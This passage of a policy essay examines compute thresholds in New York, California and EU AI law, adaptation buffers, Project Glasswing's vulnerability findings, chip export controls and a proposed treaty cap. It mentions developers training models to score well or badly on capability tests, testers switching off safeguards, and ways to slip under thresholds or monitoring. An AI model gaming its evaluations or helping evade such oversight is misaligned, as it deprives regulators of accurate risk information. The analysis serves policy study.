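New York's legislature first passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. That cost is for the final training run, calculated at average published US cloud prices when training starts. A company counts as a large developer only if it has also spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

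The first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This was an unusual attempt to cover copies as well as originals, but the limit was too high to cover cheap copies. Training a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 on a closed model's outputs might cost only $15,000 to $146,000, as estimated earlier. Buying the outputs could cost millions, but that spending probably wouldn't count as compute for the student's final training run. Even DeepSeek-V3's complete official training, at $5.576 million, would only just have exceeded the limit.

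The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 10^26 limit but drops the compute-cost test and the distillation clause. Switching to a revenue test narrows the group of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

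Suppose a new company uses investors' money to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for $307 million, and has $50 million in revenue. The first version would have applied to it in full. Under the final text, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It still has to report critical safety incidents, but the clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties for failing to do so names only large developers.

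Other parts of the Act also became weaker. The first version banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text removes this ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

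### The European presumption

The EU's threshold works differently because exceptions can be made for models on either side of it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can then argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

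Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

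This rule exempts almost everyone who adapts a model, including some who could change its capabilities considerably. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so someone could use about 760,000 H100-hours, worth roughly $2.3 million, to modify it before the rule applied. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning stage took about 258,000 chip-hours. Similar training in hacking skills could make a model more dangerous without making whoever modified it a provider under the guidelines.

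The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

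### Dollars or operations

A dollar threshold is easy to understand and protects small companies, since a developer who can't spend $100 million can't exceed it. But the amount of compute it allows changes with the price of chips, whereas a FLOP threshold allows the same amount every year. Neither threshold adjusts for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

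Suppose a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 turns out to have a dangerous capability. Suppose also that hardware becomes 1.3 times as cost-effective each year and that the compute needed to match the model falls threefold a year, a rate at the low end of the estimates discussed earlier.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
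| Compute allowed by a $100 million limit | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Compute allowed by a 10^26 FLOP limit | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Compute needed to match the model | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Cost of matching the model | $205 million | $53 million | $3.5 million | $227,000 |

Both limits cover the original model, but after a year a developer can reproduce it without exceeding either. After about two years and one month, the reproduction also falls below the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP. The dollar limit loosens over time, but the choice between dollars and FLOP makes little difference to a developer reproducing the model when costs fall this fast.

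SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have loosened its dollar limits further by raising them each year in line with consumer prices. Compute usually gets cheaper even as other things get more expensive. With 3% inflation, a $100 million limit would rise to $116 million after five years and allow 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Chip prices can also rise for a time, which makes a dollar limit stricter. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP cost $97 million when an H100 rented for $2 an hour, but it costs $143 million at $2.95. If $100 million had been the only test, the same run would have been exempt in 2025 and covered in late 2026. A dollar limit is also stricter on developers who use their chips less efficiently. At $2.95 an hour, a $100 million limit covers runs above 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a developer with 30% utilisation, and runs above 6.1 × 10^25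 FLOP for one with 50%.

The combined test in SB 1047 avoided some of this instability, because a model had to exceed the FLOP limit as well. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run cost $139 million, so whether a model was covered usually depended on the FLOP limit. It would have depended on the dollar limit only if the hourly price had fallen below $1.44, or below 48 cents for fine-tuning.

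### Is training compute a good first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable single measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can, at least in principle, verify it. Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures risk accurately, and they would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

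If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. That mistake is tolerable if the duties are light, but not if the law bans the model or requires very expensive safeguards. Missing a dangerous model is more worrying, because a model below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks the filter makes too many such mistakes. In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argues that nobody can say with much confidence how a model's compute relates to its risk, that the link keeps shifting, and that limits fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later evidence fits her argument. The smaller gpt-oss model took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but is far more capable, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

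The best reply to Hooker's objection is that a filter doesn't have to rank models correctly. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were both above a threshold, both would have been selected for testing, whatever their order. At any one time, the developers with the most compute are still likely to build the most capable models, since better algorithms help them too. The objection is much stronger against a threshold that stays in the law unchanged for ten years, or against treating every model below the threshold as safe.

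Heim and Koessler's point about verification is weaker than it first appears, because closed developers rarely publish the necessary figures. The public therefore can't tell which frontier models of 2026 exceed 10^26 FLOP, though a regulator with access to a developer's records could check. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes, to consider how easily outsiders can verify a threshold.

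### Compute spent after training

Laws that count only training compute also miss the compute a model uses to answer. Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if using more of this compute makes a model more capable, a model below the training threshold could be made as dangerous as one above it.

One estimate mentioned earlier suggests that reasoning at length can be worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If so, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. Its training compute would be well below the American limit but still above the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 while staying below both limits.

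Ord also gives the main reason to think thresholds may still be useful despite inference scaling. Returns from extra inference often level off, and getting past such a plateau takes a lot of work by researchers. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might not be able to use most of it well. But Ord shows one case in which performance kept improving as compute grew 10,000-fold, and AISI found no plateau in its simulated network attacks up to 100 million tokens.

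Counting inference in the threshold would be difficult. A model's developer knows how much compute training took but can't know how much each future user will use on a task, so the same model could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests that a two-part rule might work better, with a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26. The lower one could apply, for example, to models trained to reason at length, so developers would know in advance whether their models were covered.

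*Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that training thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but aren't enough on their own to regulate AI. It sorts possible mechanisms for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close the technology for each is to being ready. It also argues that technical and policy researchers have mostly worked on these ideas separately, so proposed rules often don't specify which working mechanism would carry them out.

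### Regulating the company instead of the model

There is a good case for a law that instead applies to companies above a certain size or with large research budgets, whatever they spend on a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so counting only a single run leaves out most of the work that produces new capabilities. A company could also reach a dangerous capability through distillation, reinforcement learning or several smaller runs. Safety depends partly on how the company guards its weights and supervises its staff, and these practices usually cover all of its models.

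Revenue is also easier to check than FLOP because accountants already audit it, and a company can't lower it by training more efficiently. The three state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

But a developer's size is a poor guide to what it has built. A large company may train nothing dangerous, which the state laws address by also requiring a frontier model. A well-funded start-up or government laboratory with no revenue still doesn't count as large. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grows from $100 million to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until 2028.

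A threshold based on research spending would cover the start-up, and would probably track the ability to find new capabilities better than revenue does. It would be harder to enforce, since companies can disagree about what counts as AI research. It could also miss followers, who avoid much of the leader's exploration. A competent follower might spend $250 million to $820 million on compute for a 10^26 FLOP model, as estimated earlier. A threshold of $500 million in research compute would miss followers in the lower half of that range.

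### Adjusting the number

Fixed thresholds can go out of date, so legislators have included ways to update them. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. SB 1047 would have let a California agency set a new FLOP threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

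The European Union's experience shows how slow it can be to update a threshold. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on a possible change. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

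In April 2026, however, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. No change appears to have followed by late 2026. Companies also have reason to prefer a fixed threshold, since a training run takes months to plan and developers want to know beforehand which rules will apply.

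A fixed threshold will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and the number added each year keeps growing. A regulator whose staff did not grow would have less and less time for each model.

Heim and Koessler consider replacing raw FLOP with *effective compute*, which gives a developer's operations more weight if its algorithms are better. In its simplest form:

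Effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic improvement since a base year

A fixed limit on effective compute would in theory keep covering models of the same capability, but nobody knows the rate of algorithmic improvement well enough to write it into a law. Anson Ho's 80% range for the yearly improvement is twofold to fiftyfold. After two years, a limit of 10^26 effective FLOP would correspond to 2.5 × 10^25 actual FLOP at the low end of that range and 4 × 10^22, which costs about $82,000, at the high end.

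### Testing capabilities directly

A law about dangerous capabilities could also apply to any model that demonstrates them in a test. It would then cover an efficient small model that has these capabilities and exclude a large harmless one. The EU Act allows this, since Article 51 also covers models found to have high capabilities using suitable technical tools. The American state laws require large developers to set their own capability thresholds and describe them in their safety frameworks.

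A capability test needs rules about how hard the tester should try. On the CyberGym benchmark, a larger budget raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 28.9% to 66.7%. If the legal limit were 50%, the same model would be exempt under the smaller budget and covered under the larger one. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on the test the law uses. GLM-5.3's memorised answers show that a high score can exaggerate a model's skill.

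The greater difficulty is that a model can't be tested until at least some of its training is done. By then a thief may have stolen the weights, or the developer may have started using the model internally. Testing every model thoroughly would also be very expensive, so a regulator still needs a way to decide which to test first. Heim and Koessler propose using compute for this, and it is hard to think of another measure that a developer could report before the model exists.

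### Combining the criteria

Combining criteria can make a law broader or narrower, depending on whether a model must meet any or all of them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act mostly required all of them, so a model had to be both large and expensive to be covered. The California agency could have raised SB 1047's effective threshold but had little power to lower it. If it had lowered the FLOP limit to 10^25, a $21 million run would still have been exempt because the bill fixed the $100 million condition.

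EU law covers a model if either its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the Commission finds it as capable as the most advanced models, and the developer of a large but weak model can ask for an exemption. This seems the better design for a measure as imperfect as compute, because it can correct mistakes in both directions. It works only if the Commission has enough staff to notice a dangerous small model and is willing to designate it, since the developer is unlikely to volunteer it.

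The nested tests in the state laws are a reasonable compromise to limit the burden on small companies. But the laws give regulators no similar power to add an unusually dangerous model to those covered if it took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

### New dangers and old ones

Much of the disagreement comes from expecting one threshold to serve two purposes. A compute threshold works fairly well for identifying the models most likely to show new dangers, since the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. It is a poor way to identify everyone who could reproduce a known dangerous capability, because the compute needed for that capability falls every year.

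The laws mostly aim to identify the most advanced models. The EU's FAQ defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model as dangerous as last year's most advanced model can fall outside the definition. California's legislature found a need to track "the very most advanced" systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. The state Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the most advanced models.

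For a capability that first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, these thresholds would cover followers only for a limited time:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a follower needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Time until a follower needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1.3 years |

The two purposes also require opposite adjustments to the threshold. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that continues and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the compute used in these runs will grow about thirtyfold in three years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have to rise to about 3 × 10^27 to select the same part of the frontier. But it would have to fall over those three years to keep covering developers who can reproduce what a 10^26 FLOP model does today. It would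 have to drop to 3.7 × 10^24 if the compute required falls threefold a year, or to 10^23 if it falls tenfold a year.

France and Germany can be right to ask for a higher threshold because AI has advanced, and critics can also be right that a fixed threshold misses efficient models. A government could set a high threshold for strict duties and a low one for a simple notice, but the low one would soon cover very many developers. The Commission's guidelines already treat most language-generating models trained with 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose models, and a training run of that size costs about as much as a house.

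Even a very low compute threshold would miss people who obtain the capability without training a model, for example by downloading weights and running them. The legislature left this problem for later when it passed SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may be needed at that time. A law aimed at everyone who could misuse such a model would have to rely on something other than training compute.

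## Policies for the period before a capability becomes affordable

If a dangerous capability will stay expensive for a while, governments and companies can use that time to prepare or try to extend it. Preparing means developers warn governments, defenders get the new model first, and society adapts. Most attempts to gain more time restrict compute. Both approaches depend on estimates of how long the capability will stay expensive. A vaccine programme planned around a three-year lead time would finish far too late if the capability became affordable in six months.

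### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability becomes affordable an *adaptation buffer*. She argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She says rules about the frontier can focus on the few largest training runs, while rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more and more people as costs fall.

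In Toner's version, the buffer begins when experts can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it:

Adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

A society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or by delaying the release of open-weight models that have it. If an open-weight model is likely to follow six months after the first closed one, a forecast made six months before the closed model doubles the time available to prepare. For this reason, Toner wants developers to test how much their models help people make biological weapons. She also approves of delays before open release. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

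She suggests using the time to retrain critical infrastructure operators, build defensive software with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as illustrations, since she isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Most of these measures need money and staff more than AI.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a way to sort such measures. They separate policies that change which capabilities exist and who gets them from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation can work at three points:

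- *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, for instance by hiding staff contact details from people who send fraudulent emails.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise those emails.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for instance through backup equipment and rapid repair plans.

These correspond to the three terms of a simple formula:

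Expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success causes, so modest reductions in all three combine into a large one. Ten attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of causing $100 million of damage, give an expected damage of $50 million a year. Halving all three terms cuts this to $6.25 million. But if cheaper AI then makes ten times as many people capable of an attack, and they are just as willing, the expected damage rises to $62.5 million, which is more than the original figure, so adaptation has to keep pace with the number of capable actors.

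Toner admits that the buffer before a capability becomes affordable might not be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or better techniques could suddenly make models that everyone already has much more dangerous. Some people reply that defenders will always have the newest model and can use it against attackers with older ones. She thinks this can partly work in some cases, but treats it as one part of using the buffer well.

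### What Project Glasswing planned

Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access to the model. The partners and other organisations would search their own software and widely used open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic was also discussing the model's abilities with American officials.

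Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The full amount of credits would pay for 5,000 searches the size of its $20,000 search of OpenBSD. Committing so much more to credits than to donations would make sense if finding flaws were the hard part.

### How many flaws were fixed

At launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by then. Later totals for open-source software are available for 22 May, in a message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), and for 2 November, on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

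| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The May total of possible flaws comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published that day. The November column includes discoveries by other Claude models, so it doesn't measure Mythos Preview alone.

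The share of found flaws that maintainers have patched makes the project look worse than it was. Many of the possible flaws are minor, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The software industry usually allows 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and that period had not run out in May, though it had by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or about 60%, would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

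Between the two dates, Claude models found about 28 possible flaws for every one that maintainers patched. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated from the early figures that just reporting the backlog would take about 2.4 years. Patching looks slower, since maintainers fixed only 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and that had no known patch, even if Anthropic found no more.

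There were too few people to check and patch the flaws. Outside security firms had to reproduce each flaw before writing a report. By November they had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of these. It sent another 3,225 reports without that check. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and credits for finding more flaws don't pay them.

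Organisations that controlled their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the less capable but publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. With control of their code, these companies gained more from a slightly weaker model than a volunteer would have gained from a head start with the best one.

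The project's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by May, but Anthropic hasn't said how many they fixed. Outsiders therefore can't judge this part of the project, which probably mattered most. A patch also protects only the people who install it.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a public relations success and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The complaint about unreleased data was fair in June. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws whose disclosure period has ended, and outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real.

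The severity ratings have proved less reliable. In April, contractors gave the same rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62%. VulnCheck calls Claude's scores inflated and objects that Anthropic didn't explain how it measured severity.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model, reached results similar to Mythos Preview's within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

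The public versions of those models have safeguards that the testers had switched off, so they didn't end the head start for everyone. Open-weight models are a better marker of when it ended. Kimi K3 completed the same attack once in ten attempts in July, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one exploitation benchmark. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's broader index. The selected defenders therefore had about four to seven months, depending on the test, before anyone could download a comparable model.

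Other defenders had less time. GLM-5.3 was either out or about to be released by 21 August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their code with the successor to Mythos Preview. They would receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but no direct access to the model, which makes misuse harder. The company also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. On 6 October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

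Four to seven months is enough time to patch a browser but not to replace the control systems of an electricity network. Glasswing probably reduced the number of serious flaws that attackers could exploit, but it gives much less reason to think the same approach would work against a threat whose defences take years to build, unless the warning comes years earlier.

### How much time a restriction can buy

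Restricting compute lengthens the lead time by making it more expensive to train a capable model. The lead-time formula also shows how much a given increase in cost is worth:

Extra lead time in years = ln(factor by which cost rises) ÷ ln(yearly factor of decline)

| Effect of the restriction | If costs fall threefold a year | If costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the cost | 8 months | 4 months |
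| Raises it tenfold | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Raises it a hundredfold | 4.2 years | 2 years |

A restriction that only makes chips expensive delays the spread of a capability by months. To delay it by several years, the restriction must make compute almost impossible to get, and even then it doesn't affect actors who don't need to train a model.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping advanced chips to certain countries. The United States has applied such controls to China since 2022, covering both chips and the machines that make them. Its policy on chips has since become less strict. In January 2026, the government said it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100, case by case rather than refuse them by default.

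Export controls could stop or delay a company or government that wants to train a frontier model. A 10^26 FLOP run takes nearly 8,000 H100s working for a year, and the chips would cost about $240 million. Someone would have to smuggle them in, install them in a building with enough power and keep them working without the manufacturer's support.

A criminal group with $1 million could buy only 33 H100s, which might arrive in a few crates. Toner thinks controls are useless for preventing someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. An attacker with less than about $10 million is likely to download a model anyway.

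Smuggling weakens the controls even at larger scales. Advertised rental prices for H100s in the Yangtze River Delta show that some reached China despite the ban. A thousand smuggled chips, worth about $30 million, could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, enough to exceed the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. Supporters of the controls can reply that a restriction can raise costs without stopping every chip. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the chip ban, rather than money, was his company's main problem.

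Nobody knows how much time the chip export controls have gained. With the controls in force, Chinese open-weight models trailed American closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, but the lag without them can't be observed. Distillation and rented access to foreign models may have made up for some of the missing chips.

Supporters also want different things from the controls, and Toner said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement about their goal. A six-month lag could count as a partial success if the aim is to limit how many frontier-scale clusters China has, but it is a failure if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals everywhere and anyone can download the tools for free after six months.

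### Identity checks on cloud customers

An actor who can't buy chips can rent them, and export controls on physical goods don't necessarily prevent this. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and tell the government about suspicious training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

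Such checks are most useful against a foreign developer who can afford a large run but wants to avoid notice. A 10^25 FLOP run costs about $21 million and uses 6.9 million chip-hours, which a provider would find hard to overlook. The customer could divide the order among many accounts, but training works badly when the chips are far apart, so the provider would still have reason to ask why a group of new customers all wanted neighbouring servers.

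Below that, the checks soon stop working. Five servers for running Kimi K3 cost $118 an hour, or about $2,800 a day, and a small fine-tuning run costs $45, so both look like ordinary business. Lowering the reporting limit far enough to catch them would mean investigating a huge number of companies, universities and hobbyists, with little chance of recognising the attacker among them.

Checking who uses a model is often more practical than checking who uses chips. A model's provider can see what users ask it to do, even when they spend very little. Anthropic already does this with its levels of access for security professionals. But the company has described networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nobody can check the users of a model that people run themselves.

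### A treaty cap on training

The most ambitious proposals would ban large training runs everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025, meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, though it also cites misuse. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22 FLOP. Countries would have to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and move them to monitored sites.

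A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much compute in pre-training. The cap would therefore stop every frontier developer and many smaller companies. No government has adopted the draft, and the paper proposing it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

A fixed cap would gradually stop working, because better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same compute. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, so that a cap of 10^24 leaves a hundredfold safety margin. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the margin is gone after 4.2 years. To preserve it, the treaty would have to lower the cap threefold every year:

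| Years from now | Cap needed | H100s that reach it in a year | Cost at November 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 79 | $2 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 26 | $680,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $76,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1, in four months | $8,400 |

After five years, inspectors would have to know what every owner of a single H100 was doing with it, and the controls would become less effective even as they became more intrusive. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

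The draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training. If that slowed the yearly fall in required compute from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years. But inspectors can count chips in a data centre far more easily than they can discover what a few researchers are testing on small models. The restrictions would also have to cover ideas that spread by email, and they couldn't withdraw methods that developers have already published.

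A cheater could also spread training over many small sites. A hundred hidden sites with 16 H100s each could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 18 days if they worked as well as one cluster. Slow connections between the sites would reduce their efficiency, but even at a tenth of a single cluster's efficiency the run would take only six months. The strongest objection is that the cheater would need about $48 million of hardware and a hundred locations where nobody revealed the secret. A state might manage this, but a criminal group almost certainly couldn't.

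A cap on training doesn't affect models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall them. A treaty could prevent a more dangerous successor to GLM-5.3, but existing copies of GLM-5.3 would keep working. A restriction meant to prevent a particular capability therefore has to take effect before the first open release of a model with that capability, when few people outside the industry may have heard of the danger.

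### The price of restriction

Enforcement can be burdensome even when it works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for large training runs, but copying a finished model has no such bottleneck because its weights are only data.

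Bernardi and colleagues object in particular to the burden that restrictions place on small actors. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A policy aimed at an absolute level of capability would eventually apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They see more promise in combining adaptation with rules for the most advanced models at any given time. Restrictions on a model's knowledge also burden legitimate users, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses can obstruct a medical student as well as a terrorist.

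Restrictions can also concentrate power. Licences and customer checks favour large firms that can afford lawyers and already own chips. Glasswing had a milder form of the same problem, because Anthropic decided which organisations could use a powerful tool first, and most of its launch partners were already among the largest in their industries. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

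Supporters of a treaty can reply that a cap would also require leaders such as OpenAI and Google to stop large training runs, although they would keep the models they already had. A temporary delay is also easier to defend than a permanent ban. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want an extra year or two for defenders, which is close to her own position. A government that wants such a delay should say when the restriction will end and what defenders should have finished by then.

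### Reporting what a dangerous result cost

Planners could make better use of a lead time if they knew what a capability cost in the first place. Developers usually publish the price of a striking success, while the failures needed to interpret it are often missing. A standard report on each dangerous result could cover five things:

| What the developer reports | What others could then work out |
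|---|---|
| All attempts and how many succeeded | cost per success, with its margin of error |
| Tokens used and price paid | cost at later prices or on another model |
| Preparation, including tools, fine-tuning and staff time | whether a less skilled actor could repeat it |
| Which safeguards were switched off | whether an ordinary customer could do it |
| The budget at which testing stopped | whether more spending might have helped |

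Anthropic has published some figures on the credits used, flaws confirmed and flaws fixed for its OpenBSD search, but not for its attempts to exploit known Linux flaws or for the Glasswing partners' searches. If it published all three figures, other developers could plan a similar programme and divide their resources realistically between finding flaws and fixing them.

AISI discloses more about its test budgets than most evaluators. It states that each model had five attempts at each short task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs of 100 million tokens on the simulated network. But ten such runs on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $850, close to the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker, so they are little evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do with the same model.

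A model that completes an attack in 2% of attempts would fail every run of a ten-run evaluation 82% of the time, and the evaluator might conclude that it lacked the capability. A lone professional with $10,000 could afford 117 runs at $85 each and would have a 91% chance of at least one success. A crime syndicate could afford more than 11,000 runs.

Evaluators should test at the budgets of the attackers they are worried about, but this is expensive. Testing AISI's 70 short tasks would cost $700,000 at $10,000 per task and $70 million at $1 million per task. A sensible compromise would be to test every task at the lower budgets, run much longer tests on a few important ones, and publish how the success rate changes with spending.

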